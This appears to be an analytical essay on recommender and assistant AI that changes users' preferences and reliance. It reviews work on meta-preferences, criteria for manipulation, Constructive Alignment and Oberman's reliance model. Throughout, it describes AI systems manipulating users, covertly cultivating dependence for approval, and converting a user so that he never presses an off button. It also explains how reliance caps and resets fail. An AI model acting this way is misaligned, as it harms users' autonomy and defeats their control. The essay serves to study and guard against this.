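Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that the model include meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. They argue that penalties on unnatural shifts and path-specific objectives both overlook that users welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, for example, has a guilty pleasure. Ashton and Franklin use the term "guilty hatred" for cases such as disliking exercise and disliking that about oneself.

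This could separate the two stories. Natural Bob dislikes conspiracy content and is presumably glad of it, whereas tired Diana may wish she liked exercise. Wishes about one's future preferences differ slightly from disapproval of present ones, since people can feel guilty about a pleasure and still intend to keep it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because so many dishes use them.

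People also care how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these attitudes preference-change preferences. Diana might be happy for a trainer to encourage her but not to frighten her with invented health warnings, even if both would get her to the gym.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing phase. This kind of consent depends on a good forecast of how preferences will change, which is hardest to make for the recommenders that change people most.

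Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a harder problem, that a recommender could change the user's meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with the user's approval. It might spend a month persuading natural Bob that open-minded people look into conspiracies, and then ask whether he would like to see some. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a process in which a system's objectives become its users' preferences through long interaction.

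Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. They leave open how easily a recommender could shift meta-preferences. If it can do so only slowly, it gives up more reward while converting Bob, but it can recover a fixed loss over a long enough horizon. Adding preferences about meta-preferences would not help much, because a system might influence those too.

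Meta-preferences also do not settle which self to consult. Converted Bob may be proud of his new interests, so his meta-preferences would favour more of the same. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone has to weigh the two. They add that the usual remedy, asking what a person would want after calm and informed reflection, already assumes a meta-preference for calm reflection. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments.

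### Four criteria for manipulation

Definitions of manipulation offer another source of missing information. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* finds that they draw on four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person increases the system's reward in training | A system may not act on an incentive, and an untrained one could manipulate people by chance |
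| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how the change will serve its objective | Researchers have not agreed on a test |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | People can be wrong about this, and even designers do not fully understand their systems |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system had not acted | Someone must choose a baseline and decide which changes are bad |

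A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad, since a system that took a harmful action once while exploring at random would count as manipulative. One possible test of intent is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts in a way that keeps its influence over them.

Incentive and intent cannot distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because their AIs have the same incentive and could follow the same plan. The difference must lie in covertness or harm, and a DR-MDP represents neither directly.

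On covertness, the paper holds that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. This seems too simple for Diana's case. When she is tired, she knows what the trainer is doing and does not want it, but a reminder she can ignore hardly coerces her. Ashton co-wrote both papers, yet Ashton and Franklin do not think manipulation has to be hidden. Someone may understand exactly how autoplay keeps them watching and still watch until two in the morning.

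Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation so that they don't have to define harm. But a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to improve learning would then be manipulative, even if the student had asked for it. Using harm as a criterion requires deciding which changes are bad for people, and the choice of a "natural" baseline can hide that decision.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates the process of influence from its outcome. It defines rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that people can examine, and manipulation as bypassing their ability to reason. The process of manipulation therefore always does some harm, but the outcome is harmful only if it changes what people believe or do and leaves them worse off.

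The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

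Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Measuring the process therefore cannot replace measuring the outcome, and a model of influence seems to need both. The outcome measure also counts people who changed their minds because of a good argument, so the researchers call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy.

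The choice between process and outcome also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Legitimate changes of value

Ammann's account focuses on the process of value change. *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. The second requirement covers reward lock-in, which definitions of manipulation can easily miss because the person's preferences stay the same. A 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same argument.

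For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, not on whether the new values are good. For example, three people come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he gets it. He could have stopped at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it, so she largely could not have stopped the change. Finley had no view of jazz until a recommender started serving videos about it. This case is mixed, because watching a video is voluntary but the recommender may encourage compulsive use.

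This explains why the same new taste can be acceptable in one person and troubling in another, without requiring a judgment about whether liking jazz is good. But being able to stop the change cannot be necessary, since people who adopt a child cannot stop halfway and may still have chosen the change freely. It may not be sufficient either, if a system can keep someone from wanting to stop. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point that needs testing against cases such as parenting and education.

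A DR-MDP has no obvious way to include this test, because the person has no actions in the model. In both stories the person returns to their original state after one step of inaction, but only the AI can choose inaction. The model's numbers stay the same even if Diana can switch off her trainer and Bob cannot switch off his feed.

Designers also need to know what caused a change in preferences before deciding whether an AI should follow it. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should ideally account for legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and might ignore illegitimate ones. In their kidney study, a participant's later answers are a better guide than the earlier ones if the participant has worked out what matters to them, but a worse guide if the participant was only tired.

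### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to put several of these ideas into one formal model, which they call Constructive Alignment. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole trajectory τ, but only by means of policies that satisfy five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person regrets the trajectory when it ends.
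- Bounded influence limits how far the system moves the person's preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape their preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. But designers would set them, and the person might not share them.

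Of the constraints, epistemic integrity most clearly separates Bob's case from Diana's, because the model tracks beliefs separately from preferences. Conspiracy content probably makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not affect Diana's. The constraint would not stop a system that changed Bob's tastes without misinforming him. It could also be too strict, because it applies to each relevant belief at every step. A good teacher may start with a simplification that makes one belief temporarily less accurate, and the constraint would forbid that.

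Inner coherence is easier to satisfy in the wrong way, because the formula adds up disagreement between layers regardless of which layer changes to reduce it. Kanwal and Tran have in mind cases such as a parent who works longer hours to support a family and sees less of them as a result. The system might then help bring the work back into line with the parent's commitment to the family. But if Bob enjoys conspiracy videos and is ashamed of it, a system can also reduce the conflict by making him less ashamed.

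### Endorsement by the final self

Reflective endorsement requires

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the person's final preference state, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is large if the person, judging from that state, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of regret the designer allows.

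Kanwal and Tran leave the exact form of $D_{\text{refl}}$ open. One simple choice is regret, the difference between the best total the AI could have achieved and the actual total, both scored by the final self. For Bob over ten steps, starting in his natural state, this gives:

| What the AI does | Bob at the end | Actual total | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows the content | Natural | 100 | 100 | 0 |
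| Shows it at every step | Influenced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Shows it nine times, then stops | Natural | −890 | 100 | 990 |

Converting Bob permanently passes the test even if the tolerance is zero, but converting him for nine steps and then letting him recover fails, because the recovered Bob regrets the whole episode. A system that has already begun to influence him could therefore reduce his regret by preventing his recovery. Diana's example has the same numbers, so a trainer that nudges her at every step passes, while one that stops at the end fails because tired Diana wishes it had never started nudging her.

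Final reward has the same weakness, because it also relies on a judge the AI may have created. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. That would help if the period included natural Bob's objections, but not if it began after his conversion.

### Influence that averages out

Bounded influence does not depend on what the final self thinks. It compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

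$$\Delta_\theta(t;\, \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

In this formula, d is a distance between expected preferences at time t under the two policies. A policy is allowed only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t;\, \pi, \pi_0) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t;\, \pi, \pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \ \text{for all } t$$

where B is a total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step.

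Suppose preferences lie on a scale from −1 to +1, and everyone stays at 0 under the baseline. A recommender moves half its users to +1 and the other half to −1. The expected preference is ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0, the same as under the baseline, so the distance is zero at every step. The policy passes even with a budget of zero, though it has moved every user as far as the scale allows.

Applying the constraint to each user separately would detect a recommender that predictably shifts some users' preferences one way and others' the opposite way, but not one whose effect on each user is random. The definition of influence in a DR-MDP avoids both failures because it compares whole distributions. Kanwal and Tran could do something similar by measuring the distance between distributions of users' preferences instead of the distance between the averages. In this example, the average distance moved is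 1.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but $\Delta_\theta$ measures how far the person is from the baseline at time t, not how far they have moved since the previous step. A cap of 0.5 therefore allows a jump of 0.5 at the first step, while a drift of 0.1 per step breaks the rule at the sixth. Limiting speed would require a cap on the change from one step to the next.

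Both flaws look fixable, but even a repaired version would treat Bob and Diana alike if inaction were the baseline in both cases. A designer who wanted to allow Diana's nudges could compare her AI with a human personal trainer, just as Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a baseline for an AI one. The judgement that her change is acceptable would then come from the choice of baseline.

Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open, along with the distance measure, the tolerances and how to represent each layer of preference. They do not claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones. They argue that once a model includes preference change, someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, and that their framework makes explicit the decisions that ordinary system design leaves hidden. For example, a company that trains a recommender on clicks has in effect set B to infinity,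 probably without discussing it.

The defence is reasonable, but explicit choices can still be bad. A video platform could choose a rival's equally conspiratorial feed as its baseline, and Bob's conversion would then use almost none of its influence budget. The company would at least have to write that baseline down, so users and regulators could object to it specifically.

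## What is power over a person whose goals stay fixed?

An AI can gain influence over someone without changing what they want. Nadia, a hypothetical driver, likes to drive home along the coast, although the motorway is easier. She installs a navigation app that keeps recommending the motorway. At first she ignores it. A year later she often ends up on the motorway because she followed the app's directions, though she likes the coast road as much as ever.

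Adam Oberman proposed a model of this kind of influence in August 2026. He was examining the old AI safety idea that an AI which can only give advice is safe because people can always ignore it. In his model, the person has a fixed utility function u, which scores each action from 0 to 1. Their reliance, ε, changes, and is defined as the fraction of their behaviour that currently follows the AI's advice.

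### Reliance as part of the state

At each step the person is in some situation $x_t$ and plans an action $a_t$, while the advisor sends a message $m_t$. The probabilities of the next situation are a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P}(x_{t+1}) = (1-\varepsilon_t)\, T_H(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) + \varepsilon_t\, D(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, m_t)$$

Here $T_H$ describes what happens when the person carries out their own plan, and D what happens when they do as the message directs. If ε is 0.3, Nadia takes the app's route on three trips in ten and her own on the rest. Reliance then changes according to

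$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

η(m) is how strongly a message m cultivates reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. Suppose the app only tells Nadia to turn left or right, with no map from which she could learn the way. If η is 0.1 a day for these messages and δ is 0.05 a day, her reliance rises from zero to 10% after one day and 18.5% after two, and levels off at two-thirds. If the app then switched to messages that cultivate no reliance, her reliance would halve in about two weeks.

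A message's power to cultivate is separate from what it recommends. The app could increase Nadia's reliance while recommending the coast road she would have taken anyway, and someone checking its recommendations would notice nothing wrong.

Chen et al. (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had already modelled a person's trust as a hidden state that a robot infers from the person's actions and may deliberately raise or lower. Their robot did this to improve the team's performance, whereas Oberman considers an advisor rewarded for approval and asks how much the person could lose.

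### Two measures of power

Oberman compares the power of the two sides by what each can bring about. The standard tool for this is an occupancy measure, a tally of how often each combination of situation and action comes up, in which later occurrences count for less. If Nadia takes the coast road today and the motorway every day afterwards, and each day counts for 90% as much as the one before, the coast road's entry is 0.1 and the motorway's is 0.9. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the entry for situation s and action a under policy π is

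$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big[\, p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots \,\big]$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the person is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying each entry by its utility and adding up gives the person's average utility per step, whatever their utility function is. So if one person can bring about every tally that another can, they have at least as much power, whatever either of them wants. Often, though, each can bring about tallies that the other cannot, and then this comparison gives no answer. For an answer in every case one needs a single number, and Oberman sets four requirements for it:

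- It should not depend on an assumed probability distribution over what people want.
- It should measure steering and not luck, so that someone who gets good things whatever they do does not count as powerful.
- Its zero and its one should mean something definite.
- It should support an index of how much a person has lost.

By his account, Turner's POWER, which averages over possible goals, fails the first two requirements, and empowerment, which ignores goals, fails the last.

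He measures the person's power by the value they can guarantee whatever the advisor says:

$$W_u(x, \varepsilon) = \max_\pi \min_\sigma V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x, \varepsilon)$$

The person picks a policy π, the advisor picks the most damaging messaging strategy σ, and V is the resulting discounted total of u. The calculation holds reliance at its present level. If Nadia scores the coast road at 1 and the motorway at 0, the worst the app can do is send her down the motorway whenever she complies, so she can guarantee 1 − ε per trip.

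The advisor's power is how far it can move events from the person's default course. Let ρ(x) be the most that a message could change the probability of any event if the person were certain to obey the message. With reliance at ε, the advisor can change that probability by at most ερ(x). The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a similar definition in 1957, which treats power over someone as the ability to make them act differently from how they would have acted anyway.

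### Why reliance lowers the guarantee

Oberman's Lemma 1 states that more reliance never raises the value a person can guarantee, and this holds for every utility function:

$$\varepsilon' \geq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; W_u(x, \varepsilon') \leq W_u(x, \varepsilon)$$

The proof shows that an advisor with more influence can always imitate one with less. Suppose Nadia follows the app half the time, and we want to limit its effect to what it would be if she followed it 20% of the time. With probability 0.4, the app sends the message it would have sent at 20% reliance. Otherwise, it recommends whatever Nadia was already going to do. Half of 0.4 is 0.2, so the app steers a fifth of her trips and she drives the rest as she intended. An advisor at 50% can therefore do everything that one at 20% can, so the worst it can do is at least as bad.

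This argument needs Oberman's Echo assumption, that for any action the person might take, the advisor can recommend exactly that action, with the same effects. Without it, reliance could make a person safer. For example, if an app could only recommend an excellent short cut that its users did not know, they could guarantee themselves a better outcome by following it more often. Under Echo, the app can also not recommend the short cut, and a worst-case guarantee has to allow for that. Oberman considers the assumption realistic for language models, which can recommend almost anything.

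He also limits the size of the loss. Let $V_u^{\text{alone}}$ be the most the person could get with no advisor. Then

$$0 \leq V_u^{\text{alone}}(x) - W_u(x, \varepsilon) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ at 0.9, the highest possible total is 10, and the bound allows 5% reliance to reduce that total by half. Nadia would lose only 0.5, because one trip on the motorway does not affect the next. The bound is larger because it has to cover cases in which following a single message can ruin everything afterwards. Once ε reaches 1 − γ, here 10%, the bound is as large as the highest possible total and no longer rules anything out.

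A well-meaning advisor does not change what a person can guarantee. If the app always recommended the coast road, Nadia would take it every day, but she could still guarantee only 1 − ε because she could not fully resist the app if its recommendation changed. Political philosophers who define freedom as non-domination object to a person being in this situation for a similar reason.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

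An advisor able to build up reliance still needs a reason to do it. In the model, that reason is approval. Each round the advisor earns

$$r(m, \varepsilon) = q(m) + \alpha\varepsilon$$

where q(m) is the approval that the content of the message earns and αε is a bonus from reliance, on the assumption that people who already defer to an advisor question its answers less and rate them higher. The advisor has two options. It can answer, which earns the most approval now and builds no reliance, or cultivate, which earns c less now and raises reliance.

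If reliance does not fade, cultivating once from zero costs c and adds αη to every later round. Those additions are worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total, so cultivation pays if γ is above a threshold:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c}$$

An advisor who cultivates a habit in a person gives up some reward now for more later, so only patient advisors do it. In Becker and Murphy's model of addiction, impatience instead favours the habit, because the person who acquires it, rather than an advisor, does the planning.

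In Oberman's worked example, α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, so the threshold is about 0.909, and the advisor has γ = 0.95. Each round, the person chooses between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. Both kinds of message recommend the easy alternative, so the advisor decides only whether to build reliance. Every session starts with reliance at zero.

In a session of 15 rounds, cultivating in the first round raises approval in the other 14. The gain is

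$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.0973$$

which is less than the cost of 0.1. A sixteenth round brings the gain to about 0.1020, and cultivation pays. The advisor's best policy therefore never cultivates in fifteen-round sessions and does in sixteen-round ones.

The change at sixteen is small, however. Working through the same sums for other lengths gives:

| Length of session | Rounds spent cultivating | Reliance reached |
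|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The advisor stops at 47% because each further message has less independent behaviour left to convert. As γ approaches 1, the stopping point approaches 100%.

The result is also sensitive to fading. With δ at 0.05, the threshold becomes $c/(\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta))$, or about 0.952, so an advisor with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether a real assistant is above or below the threshold.

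Oberman assumes the approval bonus rather than deriving it, and the evidence for it is indirect. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the assumption, but the study compared different conversations, whereas Oberman assumes that the same person rates the same answer more highly as their reliance grows. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice and said they regretted it, so any bonus may disappear once people notice how reliance has harmed them.

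### What the safeguards limit

To compare safeguards, Oberman defines a disempowerment index, which is how much less the person can expect at time t than they could have secured alone at the start. With $u_0$ for the person's utility function at the start, it has three terms:

$$\text{Dis}_t = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V_{u_0}^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - V_{u_0}^{\text{alone}}(x_t)\big]}_{\text{displacement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V_{u_0}^{\text{alone}}(x_t) - W_{u_0}(x_t, \varepsilon_t)\big]}_{\text{channel}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Ben}_t\big]}_{\text{benevolence}}$$

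Displacement is the loss from ending up in a worse situation. The channel term is how much less the person can guarantee from that situation because they rely on the advisor. The benevolence credit is how much better off the advisor's actual messages leave them than the worst possible messages would. If the advisor always recommends the coast road, the credit cancels the channel term and the index is zero.

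| Safeguard | Channel loss | Displacement | Incentive to cultivate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at launch that reliance is low and that no single message can do much | No limit | No limit | Remains |
| Cap on reliance, enforced from outside | Limited | No limit | Remains, unless the cap is very low |
| Regular reset of reliance to zero | No limit in general | No limit | Removed if sessions are short enough |

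The check at launch fails because it compares each message's effect with the person's current reliance. No message's effect can exceed that reliance, so every message passes, including those that raise reliance for the next round.

A cap works better, but it has to be tight. With γ at 0.95, the bound on the channel loss is informative only for caps below 5%. A cap also does nothing about changes that people cannot reverse. Suppose each day is worth 1 to Nadia while she lives by the coast and 0 after she moves inland, and she can never move back. If an advisor tells her to move every day and a cap holds her reliance at 1%, she has less than a 3% chance of still living by the coast after a year. Her expected loss, discounted from the first day, is about 3.2 out of 20, which is within the bound. But the displacement term is recalculated over her whole future at each date, so it rises towards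 the full 20.

The model does not cover who could enforce a cap or how they would measure reliance. Oberman notes that any institution imposing one would consist of people who use AI themselves.

A reset removes the advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance when sessions are short (15 rounds or fewer in the worked example). An advisor that cultivates reliance anyway could still bring it to 13% by round 15.

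The bigger difficulty may be that a reset has to work on the person. Developers can wipe a chatbot's memory, but Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found signs that this would not be enough. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. People reported following its advice more as the days passed, even in the group whose chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next, which in the model's terms is a rise in ε.

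### What one number leaves out

Oberman calls the single number ε a caricature. Nadia might follow directions blindly in a strange city and hardly at all near home, or trust an assistant about routes but not about medicine. Her average reliance could then be low even if she relies almost completely on the assistant in the few decisions where bad advice would do the most damage. Oberman expects the results to hold for other rules under which reliance grows more slowly as it nears its maximum and fades without use.

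In the model, reliance also never depends on the quality of the advice. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) show in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* that in practice it does, to some extent. They asked 917 people questions about short news videos, and most participants could watch the videos or ask an AI assistant. Between the first round and the third, the share of answers that came from asking the AI without watching the relevant part rose by about 15 percentage points. For one group, the assistant began giving false answers in the third round, and accuracy among those who had not watched fell to around 20%. But more people in that group checked the assistant's answers against the video. For the shortest videos, 15.7% did so, compared with 7.9% of those whose assistant kept giving true answers.

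That assistant had built up reliance just by being right. In Oberman's worked example, a plain helpful answer builds no reliance, so removing the advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance keeps it at zero. If good answers also build reliance, it will grow even when the advisor has nothing to gain from it.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this possibility. Their learner hands a fraction of tasks to an AI, and that fraction rises whenever the AI does better than the learner. The learner's skill grows with practice and decays without it. The model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation, and the starting point determines which one the learner reaches. For one choice of parameters, a learner as skilled as the AI ends up with full skill if they start by delegating less than a third of their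 tasks, and with none if they start by delegating more. A better AI makes the no-skill outcome more likely, even though nobody in the model is trying to make the learner dependent.

Oberman's model leaves out loss of skill, because what the person can do alone, $T_H$, never changes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)* reports that in arithmetic and reading experiments, people who used an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it did worse afterwards, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, found that among 50 regular drivers, those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. A reset would bring Nadia's reliance back to zero but would not restore her knowledge of the roads.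 Oberman accepts that this is a further loss, which neither a cap nor a reset would limit.

Whether losing a skill to a tool counts as a loss of power is debatable. Sharma and colleagues hold that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, as long as they can still see their situation accurately and act on their values. Oberman's measure is stricter about reliance because it considers what would happen if the GPS worked against its user.

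Finally, the person in the model cannot learn from advice. They either do what a message directs or carry on with a plan made without reading it. If the app reports that a bridge is closed, Nadia may obey the instruction to turn left, but she cannot use the news to work out a better route. Oberman shows that a person who could use messages in this way could guarantee at least as much, so his figures may overstate that person's loss. The two kinds of person can guarantee the same amount when reliance is zero or total. He leaves open whether, between those extremes, more reliance always lowers the guarantee of a person who can learn from messages.

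### If Nadia came to prefer the motorway

Oberman leaves changes in the person's utility to future work. Suppose Nadia's scores reverse after a year of motorway driving, so that she gives the motorway 1 and the coast road 0. Using her new scores in the index causes a problem only for displacement, because it is the only term that compares two dates. The channel loss and the benevolence credit each compare two values at time t, so both can use the new scores consistently. Displacement would subtract what Nadia can secure, measured by her new scores, from what she could secure before, measured by her old ones, which requires a common scale for the two sets of scores.

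Taken at face value, the scores would give Nadia an index of zero even though the app had reversed her tastes. Displacement is zero because she could get full marks alone with either her old or her new tastes. The benevolence credit cancels the channel loss because the app recommends the road she now prefers.

Keeping the original scores throughout avoids the comparison, and Lemma 1 still holds because it applies to any fixed utility function. But the definition of the benevolence credit assumes that the person still acts to maximize $u_0$, which ensures that the credit is never negative. The new Nadia takes the motorway even on the trips she plans for herself. She gets nothing by her original scores, less than the 1 − ε per trip she could have guaranteed, so the credit becomes negative. Even if a cap held her reliance at 1%, she would still lose everything that $u_0$ measures.

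## What is power over a person whose goals the interaction produces?

If the app has changed what Nadia wants, it is unclear which goals to use to measure the power she has lost. Political theorists faced a similar problem long before anyone raised it for AI. They disagreed about whether someone who shapes what other people want has power over them, and about how to tell.

### What someone would otherwise do

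Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, measured power by its effect on behaviour. If A can act in a certain way or not, A's power over some response by B is

$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the response if A acts, and $p_2$ is its probability if A does not. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request makes no difference, so on that basis Dahl has no power over Jones's reading. If he threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99%, and his power is 0.98.

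Calculating M requires no knowledge of what Jones wants or what Dahl intends. Dahl even allows for negative power, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request always makes the boy go swimming instead. The father affects his son's behavior, but not in the way he intended. The measure therefore suits recommender systems, which may change people's politics without aiming to.

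This measure of power needs a baseline of behaviour, and after a long interaction the AI may have produced that baseline. Suppose Bob can also search for conspiracy videos himself. Natural Bob never would, but converted Bob does so every day. The AI's power over his searching is 1 if measured from before his conversion, but 0 if measured on a single day afterwards, because he will search that day whatever the AI does. A day-by-day comparison therefore shows less power the more thoroughly an AI has changed someone, because the AI has to do less to maintain their new behaviour.

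### Real interests

The political theorist Steven Lukes thought that Dahl's focus on behaviour missed the most effective kind of power. His book *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974 and quoted in Social Theory Applied's *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013), calls shaping other people's desires to suit oneself "the supreme exercise of power". An observer would find no conflict in such cases, because the people under this power want what they get. Lukes therefore defined power by its effect on interests. A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests, and B's real interests are what B would choose under relatively autonomous conditions, free of A's power in particular.

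The usual objection is that nobody can observe those choices. Whoever applies the test has to decide what B would want, and may pass off their own values as B's. Lukes accepted that the judgement is partly moral. Isaiah Berlin had already warned in 1958 that rulers can use a similar idea to coerce people in the name of their true selves. He was criticising the view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains it, that a person is free only if they control their own destiny in their own interests.

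In a DR-MDP, Lukes's test amounts to choosing one cognitive state, θ*, as the standard for a person's real interests. For Bob the choice looks easy, since he had settled opinions before the AI arrived and would return to them without it. The choice is much harder for someone who has talked to an AI tutor since the age of four. They have no earlier adult self to consult, and the person they would have become without the tutor would have had a different childhood, so it isn't obvious why that person's wishes should count as their real interests.

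### Open doors

Another approach does not depend on what the person wants. Berlin came to see that if freedom meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. He concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open, including doors the person doesn't want to go through.

The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts this argument and extends it in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). He argues that if prisoners cannot free themselves by adapting their wants to the locked door, they cannot do it by charming the guard into unlocking it either, because the guard may reconsider. For Pettit, a person is free when nobody else has that kind of control over their choices. On this view, a person whose AI could close off their options at will would be unfree even if the AI never did so.

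Berlin's prisoner stops wanting to go through a door that is already locked. An AI that changes preferences can remove a person's wish to use one of the doors while leaving them all open, a case Berlin was not discussing.

### A stop button for Bob

The DR-MDP cannot represent that case, because only the AI has actions in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A person with no actions has no options to measure, whatever the AI does. The example below adds as little as possible to give the person actions. It is invented, and neither the button nor the calculations about it come from the published papers.

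Bob starts in his natural state, and the interaction lasts ten steps. After the AI's first move, he gets one chance to press a button that switches the AI off for the remaining nine steps. If he doesn't press it, the AI shows him conspiracy content at each of those steps. As usual, natural Bob gives −100 to the content and +10 to being left alone, while influenced Bob gives +100 to the content and −100 to being left alone.

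If the AI does nothing in the first step, natural Bob reaches the button. To him, nine steps alone are worth 90 and nine steps of content are worth −900, so he presses it. If the AI starts at once, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he reaches the button. He values the content at 900 and being left alone at −900, so he never presses it, even though it works equally well in both cases.

The button also doesn't protect Bob from an AI that maximises real-time reward. With or without the button, starting at once earns 800 and waiting earns 100.

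### Four candidate definitions

Dahl's measure can apply to what people want as well as to what they do. Take the largest difference that any policy of the AI could make to the person's sequence of cognitive states, compared with inaction:

$$\text{Reach} = \max_\pi \big\lVert\, \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) - \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \,\big\rVert_{TV}$$

The double bars stand for total variation, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event and ranges from 0 to 1. Bob is certain to stay natural under inaction and certain not to if the AI starts at once, so the AI's reach is 1. If Bob could have pressed the button before the AI's first move, he would have, and the reach would have been 0.

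A second definition follows Lukes, with the person's initial self as the judge of their interests. The loss from a policy π is

$$\text{Loss}_0(\pi) = EU_{\theta_0}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) - EU_{\theta_0}(\pi)$$

Natural Bob values ten steps alone at 100 and ten steps of content at −1,000, so an AI that starts at once leaves him 1,100 worse off.

Measures of a person's options follow Berlin in ignoring what the person actually wants, and there are several. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). It averages, over many reward functions R that someone might have, the best result they could achieve from state s:

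$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, V^*_R(s) - R(s) \,\big]$$

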